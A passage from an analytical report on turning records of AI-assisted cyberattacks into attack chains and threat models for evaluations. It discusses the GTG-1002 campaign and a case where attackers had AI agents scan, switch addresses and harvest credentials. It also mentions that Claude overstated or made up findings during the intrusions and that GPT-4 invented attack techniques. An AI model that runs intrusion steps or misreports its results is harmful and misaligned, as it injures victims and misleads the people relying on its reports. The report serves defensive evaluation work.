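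Klein's reply reasonably answers the complaint that defenders had nothing to work with, at least for defenders covered by those agreements, but the public still can't check the case. Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. They could confirm that intrusions took place and perhaps help identify the attacker. But they would be weak evidence of AI's part, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which leave much the same traces whether a person or an AI runs them. To check the 80 to 90 percent figure, outsiders would need to know how it was calculated and see a sample of the session logs with the victims' details removed.

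The logs can also be wrong, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries. A theft recorded in Claude's output may therefore not have happened. Anthropic says its investigation validated the handful of intrusions, and an evaluator should count those and ignore successes that appear only in Claude's output.

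AI very probably let the group work on more targets at once with fewer people, but there is no evidence that it raised the success rate. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without AI, and the operators had to check everything Claude told them. Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups could now do the same, but that is a forecast, and this group was well resourced and had built its own framework. An evaluator can use the case to justify testing whether a model can link the stages of an attack, but it is poor evidence of what novices could do.

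### The claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware

The argument over GTG-1002 is about how much AI did, but in the next case there was hardly any evidence that AI did anything. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that "AI-enabled" attackers were behind 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware events, or 80.83 percent. The working paper came from a cybersecurity programme at the MIT Sloan School of Management and was written with staff of the company Safe Security.

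The researchers labelled whole groups as AI-enabled, then counted every attack by those groups. LockBit alone accounted for 815. Under this method, all 815 would count as AI-enabled even if the group's only use of AI had been one member asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note.

Siegel and colleagues give the total number of recorded ransomware events as 2,811. A table near the middle of the paper lists attacks by ten ransomware groups by year, and its 2024 figures add up to exactly that number. Subtracting the attacks by two of the groups, Play (340) and Medusa (199), leaves 2,272, which is 80.83 percent of 2,811. So the 80.83 percent appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, with every other ransomware group left out. The table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", which would make the share 100 percent.

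The sources for the label are weak as well. For several of the largest groups, the paper cites CISA advisories, none of which mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*. For Akira, with 314 attacks in 2024, the headline of the cited page only predicts AI use, describing a group "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues credit older malware with "AI-like features" such as guessing weak passwords, which ordinary programs have done for decades.

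The wording also became stronger as the figure was repeated. In the body of the paper, the attacks were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". In the executive summary, AI "drives" 80 percent of them. By September 2025, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* said that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that attackers were deploying agents to run whole campaigns. An evaluator who read only Sivesind's version would have placed more than two thousand attacks at the bottom of the involvement table, next to GTG-1002.

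Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said that the groups he monitors don't use AI in the way it describes. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, mocked the method. MIT Sloan then took the paper down and put up a note about an update following "some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). The school also removed references to the paper from Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its site. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. Measuring AI use would be useful, but counting every attack by a labelled group doesn't measure it.

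Gooding also notes that Safe Security sells an AI-based product for assessing cyber risk, and that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme. These commercial interests are a reason to check the method carefully, but the method would be just as bad without them.

The critics' evidence also has limits. Beaumont says he has never seen an "AI ransomware" incident. That is useful evidence about malware that calls a model, because investigators can recover the malware, but much weaker evidence about AI help with writing text and code, which investigators can seldom detect. The share of ransomware attacks that involve some AI assistance could be quite high, and neither side has measured it.

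### CrowdStrike's 89 percent

CrowdStrike's figure comes from a much better source but is easy to misread in the same way. The company's executive summary describes it fairly precisely, as an 89 percent increase in "the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. The press release headline shortens this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

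An AI-enabled adversary is a group that uses AI for something. A count of attacks by such groups includes all their attacks, whether or not AI played a part, so it can rise because a group hired people, bought stolen passwords or found an easier kind of victim. It can also rise if analysts reclassify a group as AI-enabled and add its attacks to the later year's total but not the earlier year's. Busy groups give analysts more chances to notice their use of AI, so analysts may be more likely to apply the label to groups that were growing anyway. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out attacks by groups whose use of AI nobody has noticed.

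A single group could account for most of the rise. CrowdStrike says that activity by Famous Chollima more than doubled in 2025. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI-enabled groups made 100 attacks in 2024, 60 of them by one group. The next year, that group makes 140 and the others go from 40 to 49. The total rises 89 percent to 189, and one group accounts for 80 of the 89 additional attacks. The press release gives no breakdown by group, so we can't tell whether something like this happened. If it did, AI might still have contributed, since Famous Chollima used AI-generated personas to expand its operations. But that would be a finding about false identities at one group, not about AI in cyberattacks generally.

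CrowdStrike adds that most groups that adopted AI increased their volume of attacks. To judge whether AI caused the increase, it would help to know how many similar groups that didn't adopt it also attacked more. A record of which steps in each attack involved AI would be even more useful. The same caution applies to average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another, which fell to 29 minutes. CrowdStrike links this fall to AI, but it also says that intruders now move through trusted identities, and someone with a valid password can move quickly without AI.

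CyberScoop's article on CrowdStrike's later threat-hunting report gives the same figure, an 89 percent surge in "AI-enabled malicious activity" over the past year. The match suggests that CrowdStrike reused its earlier result, so an evaluator who entered both would probably count one observation twice. The named examples in the press release are more useful than the percentage for choosing tests, because each identifies a group and the step it used AI for.

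### Accepting, downgrading or excluding a record

- Accept a step as AI-assisted if provider logs or recovered files show AI being used for that step by a real attacker. Leave the other steps of the attack unmarked.
- Accept the attack as successful only if something besides the AI system's own output shows that it reached a victim.
- Downgrade a record to an attempt if the logs show a request for help and nothing shows that the attacker used the answer.
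- Downgrade it to a lead, and leave it out of any count, if the only evidence is style, a boast or a company's unexplained statement.
- Downgrade a percentage to the publisher's estimate if the publisher doesn't say what it counted. The case behind it may still be sound.
- Exclude research prototypes, attacks that use AI only as bait, and attacks that carry the label only because the group has used AI elsewhere.
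- Merge reports that trace back to the same original source.
- Enter the effect of AI as "unknown" unless there is some comparison with the same work done without it.

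## Turning reports into attack chains

A report that passes these checks is still a narrative, so someone has to break it into the ordered steps of an attack chain before evaluators can build a test from it. Two people breaking down the same report often disagree about the steps, and software has so far done worse than people.

### Coding one campaign

Turning reports into attack chains is slow. For *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed a team of Microsoft analysts, who typically needed several hours to analyse the incident in a single article. The procedure below covers one campaign.

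1. Gather every report on the campaign. Start with the most detailed one, follow its links, and keep searching until new reports stop adding anything.
2. Merge the duplicates. Ten news articles about one company's findings are one source. Check too that the reports describe the same campaign, by comparing victims, dates and attackers, because one article may cover several unrelated attacks.
3. Extract the actions. Give each action its own row and copy in the sentence that supports it. "The clerk opened the invoice, which installed a program that contacted the gang's server" contains three actions.
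4. Map each action to ATT&CK. Choose the tactic first, by asking what the attacker wanted from the action, and add a technique only if the wording supports one. Note which version of ATT&CK you used.
5. Put the actions in order. Use times if the report gives them. Otherwise use dependencies, since nobody can log in with a stolen password before stealing it. If neither settles the order, leave it open.
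6. Mark AI's part in each step, along with the person's part and the evidence. If the step happened but nobody knows whether AI was involved, write "unknown" rather than "none".
7. Mark the gaps. Go through the tactics that have no action, and separate steps that must have happened from steps that may not have. The gang that robbed the furniture retailer must have got into its network somehow, but it didn't have to arrange a way back in.

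Copying in the sentence takes time, but it lets a second person check the mapping without rereading the whole report. Sometimes one sentence isn't enough to identify the technique. For example, ATT&CK has one technique for modifying the Windows registry, a store of system settings, and another for using it to make a program start automatically. Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that even an expert may need the surrounding text to tell which of the two a sentence describes.

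The order of events is also easy to get wrong, because investigators may write up an attack in the order they discovered it. In *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, the security company SentinelOne describes trying to infer the chronology with language models. It presents the work as a preliminary feasibility study, so for now a person should check the sequence.

### The six-hour credential theft

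In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, probably for money. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to create a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents work on parts of one task. The system collected thousands of third-party credentials. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours.

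The case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the scanning and harvesting followed preconfigured playbooks. The table breaks the campaign down by tactic, based on the two news articles. "Not described" means neither article covers the step, though Google's full report or Mandiant's case file may cover it.

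| Target | Tactic | What the attacker did | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation | Initial Access | Broke into its cloud infrastructure; method not described | Unknown |
| First organisation | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Discovery, Lateral Movement | Not described; may not have happened | Unknown |
| None | Resource Development | Planned and built the multi-agent system | Coding chatbot did some of the work; the attacker supplied the prompt and instructions |
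| Third parties | Reconnaissance | Scanned for vulnerable systems | Agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose |
| Third parties | Stealth | Kept changing internet addresses and sent traffic through the first organisation's legitimate ones | Agents handled the changes of address |
| Third parties | Initial Access, Execution | Not described; may not have happened | Unknown |
| Third parties | Credential Access | Harvested thousands of credentials | Agents, following playbooks |
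| Either | All other tactics, including Exfiltration and Impact | Not described | Unknown |

For someone building a test, the most serious gap is between the scanning and the harvesting. The articles don't show whether the agents had to exploit a flaw in each system or only collected passwords that people had left exposed, which would take much less skill.

The campaign also had two kinds of victim. The attacker broke into the first organisation and then used its computers to attack others. A coder who assumed a single victim would see the break-in come before the reconnaissance, and might wrongly reorder the steps. The Stealth row is also debatable. The attacker presumably changed addresses to avoid being noticed or blocked, but ATT&CK has traditionally put the use of intermediary computers under Command and Control.

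The six hours seem to exclude the original break-in, because SiliconANGLE describes the attacker assembling the system afterwards. They may also exclude the time spent writing the playbooks, if the attacker did that in advance. Neither article estimates how long the same theft would have taken with ordinary scripts, so we can't tell from the six hours how much uplift the AI provided.

This case also shows why merging needs care. Google's report covers many attackers, but the OECD's AI incident monitor, a public catalogue, has a single entry based on coverage of it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) groups credential theft with software supply-chain compromises and extortion. Someone who coded that entry as one campaign would add extortion to the chain above, although neither news article mentions any in this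 case. Help Net Security also describes an exposed server holding more than 23,800 harvested secrets, but presents it as a separate discovery, so it shouldn't be used to fill in the end of the chain.

Google calls the multi-agent system autonomous, but Help Net Security reports that Google has not yet seen an attacker use a "fully autonomous" pipeline against a real target. Both statements can be true if "autonomous" describes only some steps of the attack. The agents scanned, fixed errors and changed addresses without help, while a person gave the instructions and may have carried out the original break-in. An evaluator who labeled the whole attack "autonomous" would lose this distinction.

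### Who or what chooses the next step

ATT&CK has entries for scanning and for stealing credentials, but a list of techniques doesn't record who or what decided to move from one to the other. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic argue that this is now a serious omission. All their observations fitted existing categories, but they found no identifiers for an AI system running a whole attack chain, deciding in real time where to go next, or carrying out steps without human intervention. They think these behaviours distinguish the most dangerous attackers.

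GTG-1002, the main example, reached the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so technique count explained only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The kind of technique was more informative. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

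These figures depend on Anthropic's score, which partly measures how much the model contributed to the harm. An attack that a model largely runs will therefore tend to score highly whatever damage it does. The low correlation shows that the number of techniques in an attack predicts this score poorly. It doesn't show that AI-coordinated attacks cause more harm, and the published argument that coordination matters relies heavily on one campaign.

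A count of techniques can understate how dangerous an attacker is, and an example shows this without the statistics. Suppose two gangs use the same 15 techniques against furniture retailers. In one gang, a person reads the results after every step and decides what to do next. In the other, a model does this, so the gang can attack fifty retailers at once. The second gang is clearly the greater threat if its model makes tolerable decisions, even though the two technique lists are identical.

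It is less clear that ATT&CK is the right place to fix this. Defenders use it to decide what to look for, and they may not be able to tell from a victim's logs whether a person or a model chose the next step. AI companies could fill in a category for coordination much more often than breach investigators could. Guru and colleagues propose categories that cut across the existing ones, which seems better than adding another technique, because coordination is about how techniques are linked. They say Anthropic is in "active conversations" with MITRE about how ATT&CK can evolve. MITRE has since added an AI-assisted campaign to its records, but that doesn't add a category for what coordinated the campaign.

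Evaluators can record coordination now by adding a column to their own tables that shows whether a person, a fixed script, a model or something unknown chose each next step. In the six-hour case, playbooks apparently determined at least part of the sequence, and the agents dealt with problems along the way. Working from a playbook in this way demands less of a model than choosing the sequence, even if the two kinds of attack would look equally automated from outside.

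### How reliably software extracts the steps

Evaluators with hundreds of reports would like software to do the extraction and mapping. Researchers usually score such software with F1, which combines precision (the share of the techniques it returns that are correct) and recall (the share of the techniques in the report that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) removed a table listing eight techniques from the end of a 2022 report on a group called Lyceum, then asked GPT-4 to find the techniques in the remaining text. The model returned 11. Two were in the removed table and the researchers judged two more to be valid, so four of the 11 were correct, a precision of 36 percent. There were at least ten techniques to find, the eight in the table and the two additional ones, so recall was at most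 40 percent and F1 at most 0.38.

The other seven techniques were false positives, including looking for other computers on the network. When the researchers asked the model to justify including that one, it replied that the report didn't specifically mention it but that many malicious programs do it.

For an evaluator, inventing a step is a worse mistake than missing one. The model filled a gap with what usually happens, so a chain that should have had a blank would look complete. Repeated over hundreds of reports, this would make attacks look more alike than they were. The figures come from one report and an old model, although Saha and colleagues say the model frequently invented techniques in their wider trial.

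The larger tests had mixed results. Büchel and colleagues reviewed 40 published works on automatic extraction and found most of them impossible to compare, because each team had used its own data and often its own list of techniques. They then rebuilt the 16 basic methods and ran them on two public datasets of individual sentences labelled by people. Language models and other trained classifiers did best when the list of possible techniques was fixed. An older approach that searches for words and grammatical patterns outperformed both in a more realistic test, where any technique in ATT&CK could appear.

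The generative model in that comparison was small, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It sometimes got stuck in a loop and printed every ATT&CK identifier, which inflates recall. Büchel and colleagues stress the relative results over the absolute scores. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) reran the methods on a different problem, and the best one still reached an F1 of only 72.5 percent on single reports.

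Haque and colleagues tested whether using several reports on the same campaign would help. They ran 29 variants on 90 reports about three major campaigns (SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j), leaving out any report that already contained ATT&CK identifiers. For each campaign, they pooled every technique that a method found in any of the reports.

Pooling reports raised F1 by about 26 percent, and most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. Long, technical reports helped most, even though they were harder to read. The best scores were 78.6 percent for SolarWinds and 54.9 percent for XZ Utils.

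That supports the advice to gather every report, but pooling them keeps every falsely reported technique and discards the order of the steps. If different investigators describe different victims, pooling can also produce a list of steps that no single victim experienced. Many AI-enabled attacks have only one original report to work from.

Up to a third of the misclassifications in this study involved techniques with similar descriptions, and in about 79 percent of those the two techniques shared a tactic. An evaluator who codes only by tactic avoids mixing up techniques that share one, but produces a less detailed chain.

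Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) report the lowest scores, in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*. They took 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports and asked seven open models to label them with techniques from a list of 211. DeepSeek-V2.5 had the best F1, at 0.22. Larger models did better, but changing the prompt style made no significant difference.

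This figure isn't directly comparable with the 72.5 percent, because the test was deliberately harder and the averaging was different. About 38 percent of the sentences contained no technique, and 40 percent of the rest contained two or more. Earlier tests often used tidy sentences with one technique each, which may be why their results looked better.

People found the task hard too. Two researchers labelled the sentences, and Ryan and colleagues measured agreement on samples with Cohen's kappa:

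κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. After relabelling nearly a thousand sentences and meeting to settle disputes, they reported an average kappa of 0.68. They didn't exceed their own target of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques. Some of the errors attributed to a model may therefore be cases where two competent people would disagree.

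All these tests used models well behind the best available in October 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Better models should invent fewer steps, but they can't recover a step that the investigator left out of the report or settle a mapping that ATT&CK's definitions leave ambiguous.

Fluent writing is not evidence that a model has mapped an attack correctly. Chen and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and found that all of them struggled to map incidents to ATT&CK but were notably better at writing coherent accounts of the root cause. Some newer methods tie each technique to its evidence. *CTI2TTP* (2026) describes software that proposes a wide range of candidate techniques and then checks each one against particular passages. *TRACE-CTI* (2026) explains that such checks are needed even when the average score is good, because an average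 doesn't show whether any individual mapping is right.

An evaluator who needs a few dozen chains can do much the same by hand. One person uses a model to draft the steps, with a quoted sentence for each, and accepts or rejects them. A second person then codes a sample without seeing the first person's answers. Ryan and colleagues used a 10 percent sample. Publishing the level of agreement alongside the chains would let readers see which steps are doubtful.

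### From many chains to one archetype

To build archetypes like the DeepMind team's seven, an evaluator has to combine similar chains. A sensible first step is to group them by the attacker's goal and main method. The evaluator then lines up the steps in each group, keeps those that recur, and records how many chains contain each one.

Grouping by shared techniques is easier to automate but can mislead. Saha and colleagues measured the similarity of two attacker groups by dividing the number of techniques both use by the number either uses. TA459 and APT12 each had five recorded techniques and shared three, so they scored 3/7, or 0.43, one of the highest scores in the set. But all three shared techniques were common ones, such as sending a malicious attachment and having the victim open it. Those two steps are nearly the same event, so a single email counts twice towards the similarity. An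 archetype built this way may contain attackers who have little in common beyond sending malicious attachments.

Choosing the most common option at each step can even produce an attack that few attackers carry out. Suppose that six of ten chains begin with phishing and four with a bought password, and that six end with the attacker encrypting the victim's files and four with theft alone. If all four attackers with bought passwords encrypted files, only two of the six who used phishing did. The "typical" attack, phishing followed by encryption, then describes only two of the ten cases. The evaluator can avoid this by basing the archetype on a real chain or by keeping two branches.

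Gaps in the reports can also distort an archetype. If three of ten chains include a step for keeping access and the other seven reports don't mention it, the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. Counting the blanks as "no" would give 30 percent, and the archetype might then omit the step just because investigators didn't write about it.

Even a carefully built archetype loses the timing, the unusual steps and most of the detail about the victim. It can also omit or overstate what AI did. If a model wrote the phishing email in one chain and searched the network in another, the combined archetype may appear to describe an attack in which AI did both. Each individual chain should therefore keep its own record of what AI did, and each step of the archetype should link to the cases behind it. Without such links, an evaluator who merged the six-hour case into a general credential-theft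 archetype would lose the playbooks, the hijacked cloud infrastructure and the unexplained gap between scanning and harvesting.

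## What the records leave out and how to allow for it

Even a carefully coded chain describes an attack that someone noticed, investigated and wrote up. The theft at the furniture retailer could have gone unrecorded at any of those stages. If the gang wrote its invoice with a model on its own computer, no AI company has a log of it. If the retailer can't afford investigators, nobody reconstructs the theft. If investigators reconstruct it, their firm may think a false invoice is too ordinary to write about.

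Evaluators can't recover the attacks missing from the records, but they can often work out which kinds are missing and in which direction their absence biases the threat model.

### Attackers outside a provider's logs

An AI company's records cover only people who use its own service. An attacker can stay out of those records by using a rival's model, or by downloading an open model and running it locally, as the PromptLock prototype did. None of the catalogues described so far counts the attackers who do this.

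The attackers most likely to leave a provider's service are probably the careful ones, so its logs will tend to over-represent careless people relative to well-organised groups. Attackers also have little reason to risk asking a large company for a phishing email when a small local model can write a decent one, whereas finding a new software flaw may justify the risk. Logs could therefore understate how often attackers use AI for easy steps, even though these already dominate the logs.

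In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that some steps typical of real intrusions were notably rare, including attacks on cloud infrastructure and on Active Directory, the system that manages logins in many company networks. They don't establish why. Attackers may already have good tools for these steps, in which case AI adds little. They may also have switched to another model, or given up after Claude refused. An evaluator who drops these steps from the tests is assuming the first explanation is right. It is safer to check whether the steps are common in breach investigations, and to keep them as candidates for testing if they are.

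The choice of accounts creates another bias. Someone who asks for one phishing email and leaves may not provide enough detail for the team to classify, so the study would exclude them. The median of 16 techniques per account is therefore probably too high for banned attackers in general. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many accounts it left out and a rough breakdown of what their users asked for.

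### Changes in what detectors look for

Detection also changes over time, so an apparent shift between techniques may reflect defenders' growing ability to detect one of them rather than a change in attackers' behaviour. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges this problem in its Sightings project, which analysed more than a million security events over 26 months. Security products generated most of the events, and nobody checked most of those by hand, so the labels depend partly on how each company had configured its tools.

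The same problem will affect future editions of Anthropic's data. Guru and colleagues say that the company is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores. If that works, next year's data on banned accounts will show more lateral movement even if attackers request it no more often than before. Anthropic has also begun to block some requests in real time on its most capable models, which could push attackers elsewhere and make the same techniques look rarer.

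A provider that stores old conversations can separate these effects by running the new classifier on a sample from the earlier year. If it finds twice as many cases of lateral movement there as the old classifier did, a doubling in the next year's count may reflect only the change in classifier. Outsiders can't run this check, but they can ask when detection changed and avoid reading much into a trend that spans a change.

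### Victims who cannot pay for investigators

Private companies investigate most of the attacks that become public, and they mostly work for clients who can pay. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) tested how this affects the published record. They collected 629 public reports by commercial firms and 71 by independent research centres, all from 2009 to 2018, and looked for attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities.

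Only 82 of the commercial reports (13 percent) discussed such an attack, and 22 (4 percent) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the independent centre Citizen Lab had found spyware infrastructure in 51 countries by 2018.

The 13 percent figure alone doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of attacks hit civil society. Reporting on APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, is better evidence. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, and the security firm SecureWorks found 36 percent in another. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. Shares of reports and shares of targets aren't directly comparable, but one would expect most reports on a group to mention a fifth or a third of its targets.

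Maschmeyer and colleagues think a firm is more likely to publish a case with an unusual method, a prominent victim or a famous attacker. A campaign against Tibetan activists had none of these, and Citizen Lab estimated its total budget at about $1,000. No commercial report covered that campaign before or after Citizen Lab wrote about it. The company Recorded Future later reported on another campaign by the same attacker, who had become more sophisticated by then.

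The main danger for an evaluator is that commercial reports leave out cheap attacks on poor victims. A threat model built from these reports will exaggerate how much skill and money an attacker needs, which is a problem if the evaluator wants to know whether AI lets unskilled people attack.

One remedy is to add other sources. Maschmeyer and colleagues compared the commercial reports with data from a helpline run by the digital rights group Access Now, which showed attacks across much of the global South that the reports had missed. They also call for more independent research with transparent selection criteria, but acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. An evaluator should therefore use these centres to find missing types of attack, rather than add their cases to the commercial count.

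Reading the appendices also helps. The security company Trend Micro reported in 2018 that the group Tropic Trooper focused on government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. The report's appendix of technical traces included a web address imitating a Tibetan news site, but the main text never discussed that address.

### What publishers have to sell

According to Maschmeyer and colleagues, the neglect follows from what public reports are for. Threat-intelligence firms sell private reports and protection, and the free reports advertise both. One researcher, then at the security firm Kaspersky, described the intended purpose as "a PR-coup". A firm doesn't have to publish anything false for this to distort the record, because it can simply publish the cases that will interest likely customers. (Inflated claims about AI's part in an attack are an additional problem.)

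AI companies have mixed motives for publishing attacks that used their models. A report about banned accounts shows that the company is vigilant, and describing a dangerous attack may also suggest that its model is powerful. But a company might not publish a case in which its safeguards failed badly. It's hard to say which way these motives skew the published record overall.

Private records may be less distorted than public ones. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined paid reports from two leading threat-intelligence vendors and found that civil society was the third most frequent target, after government and finance. Its category included international organisations, so it was probably broader than the one Maschmeyer and colleagues used. Still, the result suggests that vendors know about many attacks on civil society that they leave out of their free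 reports. An evaluator with access to paid reports may therefore need a smaller correction, although the leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

Evaluators who have only public reports can at least write down what each publisher sells, then rebuild the threat model without the publisher that supplied the most records. If a chain disappears from the model, its evidence depends on one company's choices about what to publish. The chain may still be right, but it needs support from another source.

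### Two vendors tracking the same groups

Bouwman and colleagues also tested whether paid threat intelligence gives a complete view of an attacker. Vendors forbid customers from sharing their data, so one of the researchers did the analysis as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two vendors. The team identified 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track and compared the indicators of compromise each had published for those groups between 2013 and 2018.

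On average, the two vendors had 2.8 percent of internet addresses, 4.0 percent of domain names and 2.5 percent of file fingerprints in common. The highest overlap for any group was 21 percent. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one was on average more than a month behind the other, though that finding is based on a few dozen cases.

Attackers change addresses easily, so two vendors can watch the same campaign and record different machines. Each vendor therefore didn't necessarily miss 96 percent of the other's campaigns. But if a vendor sees only a small part of a group's equipment, it may well see only some of the group's victims and methods too. A chain based on one vendor's reports could describe only how the group behaves towards that vendor's clients.

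Customers don't seem to penalize vendors for missing threats. In 14 interviews with professionals who used paid intelligence, Bouwman and colleagues found little concern about missed threats. The customers liked small, selective lists because these saved their analysts' time. That makes sense for a busy security team, but an evaluator who wants to know how common an attack is needs broader coverage.

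Evaluators can combine records from several vendors, merging those that describe the same campaign, or use a community whose members pool what they see. Bouwman and Le Pochat studied one such community in *Helping hands*. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4 percent of the domains on its blocklist, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19. So pooling added proportionally more on a new theme, which existing systems covered less well.

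### Blank spaces in ATT&CK

ATT&CK has many of the same gaps because its analysts work from published reports. MITRE names five biases in its data. The table lists them, along with this report's view of how they affect the choice of cyber evaluations and how to allow for them.

| Bias | Cause | Effect on a threat model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Analysts prefer to write about new methods | Unusual techniques look too common | Check the frequency in insurance claims or police records |
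| Visibility | A source sees only the places it monitors | Steps that leave clear traces look too important | Combine provider, network and computer records |
| Producer | A few organisations write many of the reports | One firm's clients stand for everyone | Limit how much any publisher contributes |
| Victim | Some victims are likelier to investigate or disclose | Attacks on poor or private victims disappear | Add helplines and independent researchers |
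| Availability | Analysts choose techniques that come easily to mind | Familiar entries fill up and obscure ones stay blank | Have a second coder check the full list of techniques |

These biases could leave out a lot, since even two respected catalogues of the same subject can rest on almost entirely different evidence. *Kitten or Panda?* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2026), the final version of the work that tested GPT-4 on the Lyceum report, compared ATT&CK with Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and the groups that use it. ATT&CK covered 152 groups and Malpedia 800, and only 3.2 percent of the links to source reports appeared in both.

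The researchers then looked for techniques and programs that the data linked to only one group. In ATT&CK, 34 percent of groups had at least one such technique and 73 percent had at least one such program. In Malpedia, a larger catalogue, only 24 percent had such a program. Some of that drop may occur because Malpedia lists little software for some groups, but a program can also look unique in ATT&CK just because the other groups that use it are missing. Even after the team combined the catalogues and added exploited flaws and techniques from further reports, 64 percent of groups had nothing unique to them.

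This is mainly a problem for investigators who want to identify an attacker from its methods. For an evaluator, it means that two groups with different ATT&CK profiles may pose the same threat, because the profiles may differ only because investigators examined one group more thoroughly.

Many techniques have no recorded user. Saha and colleagues found that 46.3 percent of ATT&CK techniques were not linked to any group, though an entry without a group can still list software or a campaign. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 36 percent of techniques did not appear in any of 22 major industry sources. Some of these are probably rare, but others may be common and hard to see.

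Embrace The Red's *Survivorship Bias and Red Teaming* compares this kind of gap to a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. The American military wanted to reinforce aircraft where the returning ones had been hit. Wald proposed looking at the undamaged places, because planes hit there hadn't come back. The comparison is a useful warning, but it holds only partly. Wald had good reason to think that enemy fire hit the whole aircraft, whereas attackers choose their techniques, so some blanks in ATT&CK exist because attackers don't use those techniques. An evaluator can ask whether defenders would have noticed the technique. It is probably rare if they routinely log it and still report nothing, but the blank is little evidence either way if almost nobody logs it.

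### Attempts with no known outcome

An AI company usually sees an attacker's preparations but not the result, which the victim sees. A threat model based on account records will therefore give too much weight to things people often try and then abandon. Anthropic's risk score can't correct for this because it also counts malware with no known victim.

Breach datasets have the opposite fault, because they leave out failures. Measuring a success rate requires following the same attackers from the request to the outcome, so dividing the number of breaches by the number of banned accounts doesn't give one. If a provider had banned 400 accounts for seeking help with ransomware and insurers had received 40 ransomware claims, that would not mean that 10 percent of the attackers had succeeded. The 40 attackers might never have used that provider, and one banned account might have been behind 20 successful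 attacks that the insurers never heard about.

When the outcomes of some attempts can't be established, an evaluator can still work out the limits of the success rate. If 10 of 100 attempts are known to have succeeded, 15 are known to have failed and 75 are unresolved, the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 85 percent. Discarding the unresolved cases would give 40 percent, but that assumes they succeeded as often as the known ones. They probably didn't, because a success that harms someone is more likely to come to light than a failure.

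### Correcting the counts

If an evaluator can estimate how often each kind of attack reaches the records, there is a simple way to allow for the missing ones:

estimated total = recorded attacks / detection rate

The detection rate here is the chance that an attack of a given kind ends up in the evaluator's records. Someone has to notice the attack, investigate it and publish the result. If people notice 40% of these attacks, investigate 25% of those they notice and publish results for 20% of those they investigate, the detection rate is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02.

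In the invented example below, the evaluator has 200 records of four kinds of attack.

| Chain | Recorded | Share of records | Detection rate | Estimated total | Share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Payment fraud by phishing | 120 | 60% | 0.6 | 200 | 20% |
| B. Mass exploitation for credentials | 50 | 25% | 0.25 | 200 | 20% |
| C. Ransomware | 20 | 10% | 0.2 | 100 | 10% |
| D. Long-term espionage | 10 | 5% | 0.02 | 500 | 50% |

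The correction nearly reverses the order, and chain D goes from the rarest attack to half of the total. But this result depends on a detection rate that is very hard to measure, because nobody reports the attack when a spy succeeds. If investigators published every espionage case they worked on, D's rate would be 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The same ten records would then imply only 100 attacks, and D would tie with ransomware as the rarest.

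The error matters much more for D than for A. If A's rate were 0.5 rather than 0.6, its total would rise from 200 to 240. If D's rate were 0.01 rather than 0.02, its total would rise from 500 to 1,000. Even if D's rate were exactly 0.02, its total would still be uncertain because the count is so small. Ten records are compatible with an average of roughly 5 to 18, so the total could reasonably be anywhere between about 240 and 920.

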